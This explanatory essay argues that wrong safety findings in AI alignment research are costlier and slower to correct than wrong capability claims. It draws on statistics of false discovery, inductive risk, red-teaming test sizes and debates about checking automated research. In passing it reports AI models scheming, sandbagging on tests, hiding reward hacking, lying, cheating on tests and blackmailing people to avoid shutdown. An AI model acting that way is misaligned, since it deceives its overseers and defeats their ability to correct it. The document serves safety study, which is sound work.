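# Why false positives cost more in alignment research than in capabilities research

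## What a false positive is and what determines its cost

In AI research, a false positive is a finding that a method, fix or model has a good property when it does not. For example, a team might report that a new training method makes a language model better at mathematics when the improvement was due to chance. Another team might report that a change in training has stopped a model from deceiving its users, when the model has stopped only on the questions the team asked. People who work on AI safety often consider the mistake about deception more harmful, because somebody soon notices that a model cannot do mathematics, whereas a developer may release a model partly because of a wrong report about its honesty. Whether the mistake does more harm depends on how long people believe it and what they do in the meantime.

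### Alignment, capabilities and what researchers can measure

Capabilities research tries to make AI systems do more, or do it more efficiently. Alignment research tries to make them pursue what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do. Anthropic's strategy statement *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts projects this way and divides alignment research in two. "Alignment capabilities" research develops new training methods for making systems more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" evaluates whether systems are really aligned, and whether the training methods would still succeed on stronger systems. False positives can arise in both kinds of alignment work, but a wrong evaluation does extra damage because evaluations are supposed to expose training methods that fail.

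Alignment and capabilities research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both better behaved and easier to sell. Anthropic considers it safety research but notes that the safety community often debates whether it "really" was. How much harm an error does depends more on the claim being made than on the project's label. Paying customers will test a claim that this training makes a model more useful, but they are poorly placed to test a claim that it makes the model honest about things they cannot check. Below, "safety finding" means a claim of this second kind, either that a model lacks some harmful behaviour or that a mitigation (a change to a model or its training meant to reduce such behaviour) has worked.

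Ground truth is the true answer to the question a test tries to settle, known independently of the test. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the property of interest, such as an honesty score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Anthropic considers constant contact with ground truth crucial to scientific progress and treats experiments on AI systems as its main source. But an experiment supplies ground truth only about the thing it measures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which deals with ten known failures, describes its own benchmarks and automated audits as "only proxies for deployment misalignment", meaning misbehaviour once the model is in use. Its experiments also did not establish whether the gains persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

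Medicine has long faced this problem. A drug trial may measure a laboratory value instead of death or recovery, but that value supports a claim about recovery only if it predicts recovery in the patients who will take the drug. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the same point about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only on one class of requests, which is very rare in the test but makes up nearly all of real use. The test can come back clean even though the model misbehaves almost constantly in use. A clean result therefore places no upper limit on the rate of harm in use without some assumption linking the test questions to the real ones.

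### Which mistake is the false positive

The opposite error is a false negative, a finding that a method, fix or model lacks a property it has. The two are easy to confuse because which one an error counts as depends on the question. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop concealing its mistakes, and the model still conceals them. If an evaluator asks "did the fix work?" and answers yes, the error is a false positive. If the evaluator asks "does the model still conceal its mistakes?" and answers no, the error is a false negative. The consequences of trusting the model are the same in both cases.

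Published work uses both conventions. Kaur calls deploying an unsafe model a false negative and a needless delay a false positive. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, discusses tests of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, where a false positive makes the chemical look more harmful than it is and leads to overregulation. In drug trials the convention is reversed. *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?* (2017), a paper on the European Food Safety Authority, points out that a company has to reject the hypothesis that its medicine has no effect, whereas a company seeking approval for a food has to reject the hypothesis that there is an effect.

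From here on, "false positive" means a wrong conclusion that something has a good property, such as that a fix works, a model is honest, or a new design is faster. Wrongly calling a safe model dangerous is therefore a false negative, which is the reverse of how Kaur uses the two terms.

The usual 5% standard in statistics limits only one of the two errors, and the starting hypothesis determines which. *Comparative safety assessment of genetically modified crops* (2023) contrasts two tests for crop trials. In a difference test, the analyst starts by assuming that the modified plant and the ordinary one are the same, and the 5% standard limits the chance of finding a difference that does not exist. In an equivalence test, the analyst assumes a difference of at least a certain size, and the standard limits the chance of wrongly declaring the plants equivalent. European regulators chose equivalence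 testing for field studies of pesticides and bees, which take place when earlier tests have failed to exclude a risk. Under the standard approach, according to the *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* (2023), people often read a failure to find harm as a complete lack of effects.

The same misreading is easy to make when an evaluator looks for misbehaviour in an AI model, finds none and reports the model as safe. The chance of a wrong "safe" is then the chance that the search misses the misbehaviour, which may be far above 5%. Kaur calculates this chance for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely cited collection of adversarial requests. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred has a 0.5% chance of giving none during the test. If it does so on one prompt in a thousand, the chance is 59%.

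### How often positive results are wrong

Even when researchers hold the false positive rate at 5%, far more than 5% of their positive results can be wrong. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) shows that the share of wrong results depends on the proportion of tested ideas that are good, the power of the test (the chance that it detects an effect that exists), and the false positive rate (the chance that it reports an effect when there is none). *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) works through a simple case in which 100 of 1,000 ideas work. With 80% power, the tests detect 80 of those 100. With a 5% false positive rate, they also pass 45 of the 900 ideas that don't work. So 45 of the 125 positive results, or 36%, are wrong.

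In Ioannidis's notation, R is the ratio of ideas that work to ideas that do not, 1 − β is the power and α is the false positive rate. The share of positive findings that are true is

(1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

which comes to 64% when R is 100/900. The result moves a great deal with the inputs. Colquhoun gets only 6% wrong if half of all ideas work. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* (2018) keeps the 10% and lowers the power to 30%, a level it describes as common in neuroscience, and 60% of the positives are then false.

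Bias increases the number of false positives. Ioannidis defines bias as anything in the design, analysis or presentation of a study that turns what should have been a negative result into a positive one. If that happens to a tenth of the would-be negatives, the number of false positives in the 1,000-ideas case rises from 45 to about 131 under his formula.

| Assumptions, for 1,000 ideas | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are wrong |
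|---|---|---|---|
| 10% work, 80% power | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 50% work, 80% power | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 10% work, 30% power | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 10% work, 80% power, bias in a tenth of would-be negatives | 82 | about 131 | 61% |

Ioannidis expects more bias where researchers have more freedom to choose definitions and outcomes. He contrasts death, an outcome everyone agrees on, with the many rating scales for schizophrenia. Honesty in a language model looks much more like the rating scales. Choosing the best of many noisy results adds further bias, which becomes important once machines run the experiments.

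Critics have objected to the claim in Ioannidis's title. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) agrees that more claims are false than many people suspect, but finds the proof partly circular, because the model allows even a good study to supply only modest evidence. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) reports that other critics consider the model's assumptions too pessimistic. These objections don't change the arithmetic of the 1,000 ideas, but they are a reason not to treat 36% as an estimate for any real field. The 10% is a guess, and Colquhoun remarks that researchers usually cannot know the true figure.

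Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a reply to Ioannidis, that replication helps a lot. If all 125 positive results go through a second test with the same error rates, about 64 true ones and two false ones survive, and the share of wrong results falls from 36% to about 3%. But the second test must be independent. If both tests rely on the same proxy, and it doesn't track the property of interest, the second will mostly repeat the mistakes of the first.

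If alignment research and capabilities research had the same share of good ideas and equally good tests, each would produce the same 45 false positives. Any difference in cost would then have to come from what happens after the false positives occur.

### What one false positive costs

While people believe a false positive, they waste effort on it: they build on the method, run it in training and neglect alternatives. Sooner or later somebody may also take a major decision because of it, such as releasing a model or committing a large training run. A simple model puts the two together. The expected cost of one false positive is

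w/r + [d/(d + r)] × L

Here w is the waste per month while people believe the finding, and r is the monthly rate of correction. Correction takes 1/r months on average, or two months if r is one half, and the waste over that time is w/r. d is the monthly rate at which somebody makes a major decision based on the finding, and L is the loss from that decision.

The fraction d/(d + r) is the chance that the decision comes before the correction, assuming that each can happen at any moment, at a steady rate. If decisions arrive three times as fast as corrections, a decision comes first in three cases out of four. The fraction also equals the average time to correction divided by the sum of the average time to correction and the average time to decision.

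In this example with invented numbers, a major decision comes after four months on average. If correction takes one month on average, people act on the error before they discover it in 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of cases. If correction takes 24 months, they do so in 24/(24 + 4), or 86%. In both cases, the waste is 1 unit a month and the loss from the decision, L, is 100 units. The quickly corrected error then costs 1 + 20 = 21 units, and the slowly corrected one costs 24 + 86 = 110, more than five times as much, although the bad decision is equally harmful in both cases. An argument that alignment errors cost more therefore needs only slower correction as a premise, not catastrophe, though a larger L would widen the difference in units.

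The 86% is only a rough estimate. If decisions take a year on average, the two chances drop to 8% and 67%. The model also assumes steady rates, but real organisations often examine the evidence most closely just before a big decision, which makes a timely correction more likely than the formula implies. L must include only the loss that remains after any attempt to put things right. If a developer can withdraw a bad model in an afternoon with little harm done, L is small, and it hardly matters whether the correction or the decision comes first.

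The formula also implies that a false positive is worse than a failure everyone can see. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents and distinguishes two bad outcomes. In one, nobody finds a way to align the next system, and the researchers know it. In the other, the research looks compelling but contains undetected critical errors, and the researchers are wrongly confident that they have succeeded. Researchers who know they have failed can still hold the system back, but when they believe they have succeeded, d is as high as it would be for a real success.

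### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science use "inductive risk", Carl Hempel's term from 1965, for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The central claim in their discussion of it is that the more serious an error would be, the more evidence a researcher should require before risking it.

In 1953, Richard Rudner gave the best-known argument that scientists have to make ethical judgments when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* explains, accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work, and evidence never removes all chance of error. Accepting a hypothesis therefore means judging the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". If scientists wrongly accept that a drug is safe, some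 people may die of side effects, and if they wrongly reject it, others may die without treatment. Setting the standard of proof requires weighing those deaths against each other.

In early replies, Richard Jeffrey and Isaac Levi tried to keep such weighing out of science. Jeffrey argued that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and let others decide. Levi argued that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards, such as the 5% significance level, when they join it, and so have no room for ethical judgement in individual cases. But a profession can also choose its standard badly, so Levi's reply mostly moves the problem to the choice of standard. A single standard for claims about speed and claims about safety would be an odd choice if errors about safety were several times as harmful.

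Douglas argues, against Jeffrey, that scientists make risky choices well before they have a probability to report. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats dosed with dioxin. Pathologists re-examined the same slides of liver tissue in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and they got a different tumour count each time. The seven experts in 1990 could not agree, so they settled the classification by majority vote, and the new reading led the state of Maine to relax its rules. A pathologist who classifies borderline slides as cancerous accepts more risk of needless regulation and less risk to public health. A regulator who sees only the final count cannot undo that choice. Researchers who grade a model's answers for deception also have to classify borderline cases.

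*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019) later objected that risk assessors mainly estimate quantities rather than sort things into safe and unsafe. Evaluators could do this more often. In Kaur's example, zero harmful answers to 520 prompts indicates that the rate of harm on such prompts is probably below 0.57%, which is more informative than "safe". But someone still has to use the estimate to decide whether to release the model. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) agrees with the critics of Rudner's argument but still defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy. Alignment researchers whose results inform a release are in a similar position.

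Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the principle to alignment, arguing that the evidence behind a safety claim should grow with the severity and irreversibility of the failures the claim might conceal. Navaie takes commercial aviation as a model for the attitude but doesn't adopt its target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, because alignment has no comparable record of past failures from which to calculate such a number. Kaur calculates how much evidence a regulator would need if they considered an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay and started from even odds. To accept that a model's rate of harm is 0.5% rather than 1%, the regulator would need 915 independent prompts with no harmful answers. For rates a hundred times lower, they would need about 92,000, and the largest of the eight test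 suites Kaur examined has 2,100.

Douglas notes that, with a given test, nobody can reduce false positives and false negatives at once. A stricter standard accepts fewer fixes that fail, but it also rejects more fixes that work. Reducing both errors requires a better test, and better tests are expensive. A two-year cancer study with just 200 rats cost about $3 million in the 1990s. Where to set the standard for accepting a fix therefore also depends on how bad a false negative would be.

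## The case that wrong safety findings cost more

The usual argument for a difference in cost concerns how researchers find out that they were wrong. Two recent versions of it come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, set it out for colleagues on the institute's alignment team. Bowkis and colleagues developed it at greater length in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, with substantial help from Griffin, so the two are closer to one line of argument than to two independent ones. Both discuss research done by AI agents, but most of the reasoning applies just as well to research done by people. It has five premises:

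1. Gains in capability show up in performance that researchers can measure.
2. The true test of alignment is how a powerful model acts once it is in use.
3. That test may be too dangerous to run.
4. Alignment researchers therefore have to rely on proxies.
5. If they misread the proxies, the mistake may come to light only after deployment.

The danger of the true test raises the cost in the formula in two ways. It lowers r by removing the quickest means of correction, and it raises L, the loss from a wrong decision.

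### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Researchers learn fastest when they can try something, observe the outcome and adjust. Griffin points out that the most direct tests are often the most dangerous. Giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works, but if it fails, the patient may already be dead. Tests on cells in a petri dish harm nobody, but the cells may not respond as a patient would. Alignment and capabilities research both face this trade-off, and Griffin suspects it is worse for alignment.

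A developer who wants to train an AI system to be good at business could reward it for increasing the value of a virtual trading account, then a real one, then an entire company, by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more financial and legal risk, but the risk rises gradually, and even at the last step a reckless company could learn from several attempts. Vaguer goals can often be measured indirectly. A research idea is hard to judge by itself, for example, but a good one eventually improves benchmark scores. Griffin claims only that the feedback is not the dangerous part of automating capabilities research, which could still produce a misaligned system.

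The direct test of alignment for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would be to deploy it, see whether a catastrophe follows, and then correct the model. After a bad enough catastrophe, nobody could correct it. Safer substitutes are also doubtful, because research agents trained to produce work that human reviewers like may learn to produce work that is merely persuasive.

Medicine has steps between lab work and public sale, such as animal studies and small trials with volunteers. A failure at one of these steps harms few people, and the results carry over reasonably well because one human body is much like another. The nearest equivalents in AI are experiments on weaker models and limited releases. How well their results carry over depends on whether a stronger model resembles a weaker one in the ways that matter, which is much less certain. The drug comparison shows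 why direct tests can be unacceptable, but AI may still have useful intermediate tests.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, extends the contrast to the whole economy. People can eventually tell whether AI systems are becoming more capable by looking at revenue, and later at the production of chips and electricity, but they can evaluate alignment only by their own judgement, which may be faulty. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, while a failure of alignment might be permanent. Revenue is an imperfect measure, since a model that flatters its users may sell well. Still, a developer whose models can't do the work will eventually lose customers, and that loss rarely endangers anyone else.

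### Why later research may not catch the error

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people and AI agents study whether the next generation of agents will be safe. The result is an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment might be a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), a risk report or one person's judgement. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys the agent. The deployed agent then helps to assess its successor, so one overconfident assessment can make later ones unreliable.

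The evidence for such an assessment comes from proxies. Researchers observe a model's behaviour in tests, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, and experiment on weaker models or on "model organisms", models deliberately given a fault for study. Someone then has to judge how much these results imply about a different, more powerful system. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and that humans judge in systematically flawed ways. In capabilities research the corresponding step is usually simpler, because a team can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat.

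Other sciences have recovered from poor judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues credit such recoveries to iteration, in which scientists keep building on ideas until the bad ones fail. Iteration works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but less well in psychology, where testing is harder. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without serious harm because no dangerous decision depended on it. In alignment, the developer may deploy a misaligned system before iteration has had time to work.

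Some evidence suggests that people already learn of safety failures late. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), an evaluation of 24 leading models, reports that people increasingly discover such failures through real-world harm. It cites the AI Incident Database, which recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in the previous year, and passed that total again before the end of 2025. These figures support the argument only weakly, because incidents become more common as more people use AI, and the count doesn't separate out models that had passed a relevant test. The incidents also show that developers can often observe failures in use and respond to them. Use therefore tests such models directly and continually, and society has so far been able to bear the resulting harm. The argument applies fully only to systems whose failures nobody could reverse.

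### Why one success can prove a capability but clean tests cannot prove safety

Capability claims and safety claims differ partly in their logic. A developer can show that a model can prove a certain theorem with one correct proof, but showing that a model will never help a user make a weapon would require ruling out every request that might succeed. No finite number of refusals can prove the safety claim, and a single failure refutes it.

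Kaur gives the example of a testing procedure that wrongly reports a harmful capability once in a hundred times. If testers find a harmful output and reproduce it, the odds that the model has the capability rise by a factor of 100. Finding nothing barely changes the odds if the output is rare enough.

Many claims are less absolute than these. "This training method improves mathematics scores" is a claim about averages, so one success cannot settle it, and a developer deciding on a release may only need to know that failures are rare. Clean tests can help a lot to show this when the suspected failure is fairly common. If the question in the 520-prompt test is whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts or 0.5%, a clean run raises the odds in favour of the lower rate about 14-fold by Kaur's formula. If the question is whether the rate is 0.01% or 0.005%, the same result shifts the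 odds by less than 3%.

### The rule of three

A simple rule gives the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible. If a model fails each test independently with probability p, its chance of passing n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n tests with no failures, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it to put an upper bound on the rate of a feared side effect that never appeared in trials. If none of 1,500 patients had the side effect, it might still affect up to one patient in 500.

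| Clean, independent tests | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. The tests must resemble deployment and be independent of each other, but they are often not independent because test writers tend to produce many variants of each prompt. Kaur gives a rough correction for this. With 25 variants in each family and a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, a test set carries about 29% of the information its size suggests, so three million prompts would count as fewer than 900,000 independent ones.

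Making benchmark prompts resemble real attacks is harder. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of adversarial prompts, with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But these were ordinary queries, and the benchmarks' designers wanted to imitate attacks. How well they succeeded is unknown, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

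Testers can do better than adding prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probabilities they observed grew predictably with the number of queries, so they could forecast failures across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. If that held generally, a few thousand tests could warn of failures that appear only among millions of uses. However, the method assumes, without testing, that the trend continues over the larger number of queries.

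Skilled attackers can also get more evidence from each attempt. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur considers a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign that fails to break a model provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on an ordinary benchmark looking for a one-in-a-thousand failure. To establish the 90%, however, the testers need to try the campaign on a model they know is unsafe, and the real target may behave differently, especially if it recognises the test.

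### Models that behave differently under test

The rule of three assumes that a model is as likely to fail during a test as in use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models for sabotage by having them work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They found initial evidence that a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was not inclined to sabotage safety research. But they warned that they might miss a model that would sabotage research only when highly confident of escaping notice, or only after some other trigger. When they asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones, the models did little better than chance. This makes it less likely that the models were adjusting their behaviour to the test, though the researchers still listed test recognition as a limitation.

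Two theoretical papers state the problem in general terms. According to a theorem in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a finite set of behavioural tests cannot identify a model's underlying aims if the model adapts to being tested. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) considers black-box testing, in which the tester sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Its main theorem is that even unlimited black-box testing cannot certify that a model will stay aligned after a later update, including one with harmless training data. The theorems rule out a guarantee from behaviour alone, though neither implies that hidden faults are common. An evaluator who wants more confidence therefore needs other evidence, such as from the model's internal workings, or an argument that hidden faults are unlikely.

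### Ten studies with the same flaw

Bowkis and colleagues warn that combining many weak tests can mislead an evaluator even when every study is correct up to its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming, that all assume the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong.

The size of the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 50% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model passes every study, and a misaligned one passes each with probability 0.2. If the studies are independent, a misaligned model passes all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, and after ten passes Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is misaligned as

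(0.5 × 0.2¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1)

which is about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw lets the model pass all ten studies regardless. A misaligned model then passes them all with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰, or almost exactly 5%. The chance that the model is misaligned becomes 0.05/1.05, or one in 21. The ten results are the same in both cases, but the remaining risk is more than 400,000 times as high.

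| Studies passed | Chance of misalignment if the studies are independent | Chance of misalignment with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 4.8% |

After five studies, more of the same kind add almost nothing, but one without the shared flaw would add much more. If a misaligned model had the same 0.2 chance of passing it, an eleventh pass would cut the risk from one in 21 to one in 101.

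In practice nobody knows that the chance of a shared flaw is 5%. Bowkis and colleagues note that some connections between papers are easy to find, such as a shared technique for examining a model's internal workings, but others are not, and a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. The connections can also change. Papers that assume a model cannot interfere with its own training would fail together once a model learned how. An evaluator could avoid some of these problems by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them.

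Capabilities research has correlated evidence too. Ten benchmarks may all overstate a model's ability because their questions leaked into its training data. But customers who give the model new work are testing it without that flaw, usually at little risk to anyone. For the most dangerous kinds of misalignment, the equivalent test is the deployment that the safety studies were supposed to justify.

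### Research that only looks good

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) describes how a false positive of this kind might lead to disaster. Control research is meant to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they intend to, but Wentworth thinks most of the danger lies elsewhere. In his scenario, a laboratory builds an AI system capable of useful research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The system produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance. The alignment team can't test the work on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, so it accepts a solution that doesn't work and the laboratory moves on.

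Nobody in this scenario has to intend harm. In one variant, the system is sycophantic and finds clever arguments for the team's favourite ideas. In another, a researcher asks it to criticise its own proposal and receives a convincing answer with a fatal gap. In a third, a researcher designs a check for slop that fails to measure it. Wentworth calls this the median path to catastrophe, but he supports this claim by extrapolating from how laboratories behave today rather than by citing data on how often reviewers accept bad alignment research.

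The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that an AI system that produces slop doesn't work very well. He asks why its ideas for building a more powerful AI would succeed if its ideas about safety sound good but fail. Abram Demski, whose essay on slop prompted the objection, replies that developers can quickly test whether a proposed improvement has an immediate effect and discard it if it has none. An unreliable assistant could therefore still speed up capabilities research, because people would catch most of its mistakes there. Byrnes thinks that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building any superintelligence at all, partly because only the second task allows trial and error. The two therefore agree about the difference in feedback and disagree mainly about whether "slop" is a useful name for the danger.

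Byrnes's other objection is that he expects people to build superintelligence before they know how to align it, whether their AI assistants give them convincing nonsense or admit that they don't know. The loss L from a wrong safety finding should include only the harm that an honest "we don't know" would have prevented. If the developer would have gone ahead anyway, L is close to zero, however terrible the outcome. Demski accepts that his position depends partly on whether the people in charge would take notice when an AI system admits ignorance, because he thinks the admission is much better only if they would.

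### Which premises could prove false

One premise, that the true test of alignment is how a powerful model behaves in use, is close to a definition. Evidence could overturn the others. Wrong capability claims might survive for years, for instance if developers tune their models to popular benchmarks and customers can't tell the difference. Other teams might also refute wrong safety findings quickly if they test them hard enough before release. Researchers can check both possibilities by measuring how long it took in past cases for somebody to show that a finding was wrong after its publication or adoption.

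The danger of the true test, deployment, depends on the model and how a developer releases it. Failures in a small release that the developer can stop may be mild enough to learn from. If every increase in capability were small and every failure reversible, deployment could be a series of tolerable experiments, much like Griffin's sequence of trading accounts. One bad release would refute this only if its harm continued after the developer withdrew the model.

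The hardest premise to check is that proxies are a poor guide to more powerful systems. Griffin traces disagreement about it to two questions: how much of what researchers have learned from experiments on present models will hold for superhuman ones, and whether models will change gradually or abruptly. Wentworth expects most current alignment methods to fail even after fairly minor changes in AI. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith are more hopeful that people can check much of the research well enough. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in the models of early 2026 was often easy to catch, because the models wrote down their intentions while reasoning or took obviously deceptive actions. A method that works on such models may depend on that behavior. Researchers can test for this by predicting each new generation's behavior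 before examining it, but a run of correct predictions would not settle whether the next one will be correct.

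## The case that safety findings can be checked well enough

Carlsmith and Leike think most alignment research concerns models that already exist, so it seldom requires testing a superintelligence's alignment by releasing it. Neither proposes such a test. Researchers can measure how existing models behave, alter their internal workings and repeat one another's experiments. If these checks expose most mistakes, the monthly rate of correction, r, could be nearly as high for many safety findings as for claims about capability.

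### Three ways to evaluate research

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research into three classes by how people evaluate it: "number go up", "normal science" and "conceptual research".

| Class | How people evaluate the work | Examples from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Number go up | They see whether a clear measure improved | Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy |
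| Normal science | They run experiments, test predictions and check the mathematics | Finding out whether auditors can detect a hidden objective |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Threat models, definitions of agency, overall safety cases |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about work based on measurement and experiment. In physics and biology, researchers can keep testing a wrong hypothesis's predictions until one fails, and experts have usually come to agree. Alignment researchers have better access to what they study than most scientists do. A neuroscientist can observe only a little of a living brain, while an alignment researcher can read and change any part of a model and rerun it immediately. Alignment experiments also often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

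This kind of research can expose a misleading score before long. One of Carlsmith's examples is a study by Baker and colleagues (2025) of reward hacking, where a model raises its score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. In the study, penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning hid the hacking but did not remove it. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the hacking had stopped, a false positive that the experiment exposed.

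Developers also have a commercial motive to solve the problem. Reward hacking and sycophancy spoil code and business plans, so developers will work on them whether or not they care about safety. Companies also want AI systems to do biology, where judging good work is about as hard as in experimental alignment research. Carlsmith expects some of the resulting techniques to carry over to alignment research, though perhaps too late. He also accepts that a flawed safety case may be harder to recover from than a failed training run.

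He is much less confident about conceptual research. Philosophers, futurists and political opponents can disagree for generations because they never learn the correct answer. Some of the most important alignment work is conceptual, including part of every safety case, since someone has to combine many experimental results into a judgement about a new system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* also places some of the most dangerous errors it describes in this step. The two sides therefore agree more about single experiments than about how much depends on combining them.

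Carlsmith proposes using experiments to get better at judging conceptual work. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI assistance helps those people do better. They could also withhold a recent string theory result from a model's training data and ask physicists from other fields to reproduce it with the model's help. These methods would only need to be good enough to produce an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human researchers. He is cautiously optimistic that this will take mostly experimental work and no major conceptual advance that experiments can't test.

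### Checking that nothing is missing

Wentworth, commenting on the essay, objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. He had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to each other. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. Wentworth thinks the lower figure is the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells, and that the experimenters wrongly assumed reabsorption had removed it. Anyone who repeats their experiment will get 1 millisecond again. He expects some of Carlsmith's examples of good alignment experiments have the same kind of fault, though he doesn't know which.

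Carlsmith replied that somebody has to think of the mistake, but once they have, an experiment can usually show whether they are right. For the same reason, he doesn't count relativity as conceptual research. Einstein's idea was a great conceptual advance, but other scientists could test its predictions.

Wentworth then pointed out an asymmetry in asking an AI system whether a paper lacks any key idea. If the system names a missing idea, the researcher can usually check it, but if it answers that the paper looks good, the researcher has no way to verify that. Wentworth said he already had this trouble with language models, which sometimes flatter him and fail to mention a central confusion in his work. Another commenter suggested a lower standard, under which the system only has to raise the problems it knows about, or do about as well as human researchers. Wentworth answered that this still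 relies on an assumption nobody can verify.

Carlsmith thinks it is no harder in alignment than elsewhere to verify that an AI system has offered its best ideas, as long as the system isn't deliberately withholding them. A developer who asks for a more efficient model design also can't verify that the system has offered its best one. Wentworth roughly agreed that market pressure will push developers to make AI systems good at conceptual thinking, because all science needs it.

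That answers whether alignment research is harder to automate, but it is less relevant to how much harm errors do. If a system fails to mention a better design, the developer misses an improvement, but if it fails to mention a flaw in a safety analysis, the developer goes on believing a wrong conclusion. Reviewers can also all miss a flaw in a capability claim, but then the finished model performs badly, and the developer can see this before anyone has worked out why.

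### Several imperfect measures

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, bases his optimism on what happened to Anthropic's models during 2025. For part of that year, he was nervous enough about models trained heavily with reinforcement learning to write an internal memo. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most such models would blackmail people in simulations to avoid being shut down. By January 2026, he thought the memo had aged badly.

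He trusts automated auditing more than any other measure. Researchers give an AI agent a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and the agent tries to lure the model under test into misbehaving. A separate model grades the conversation. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time.

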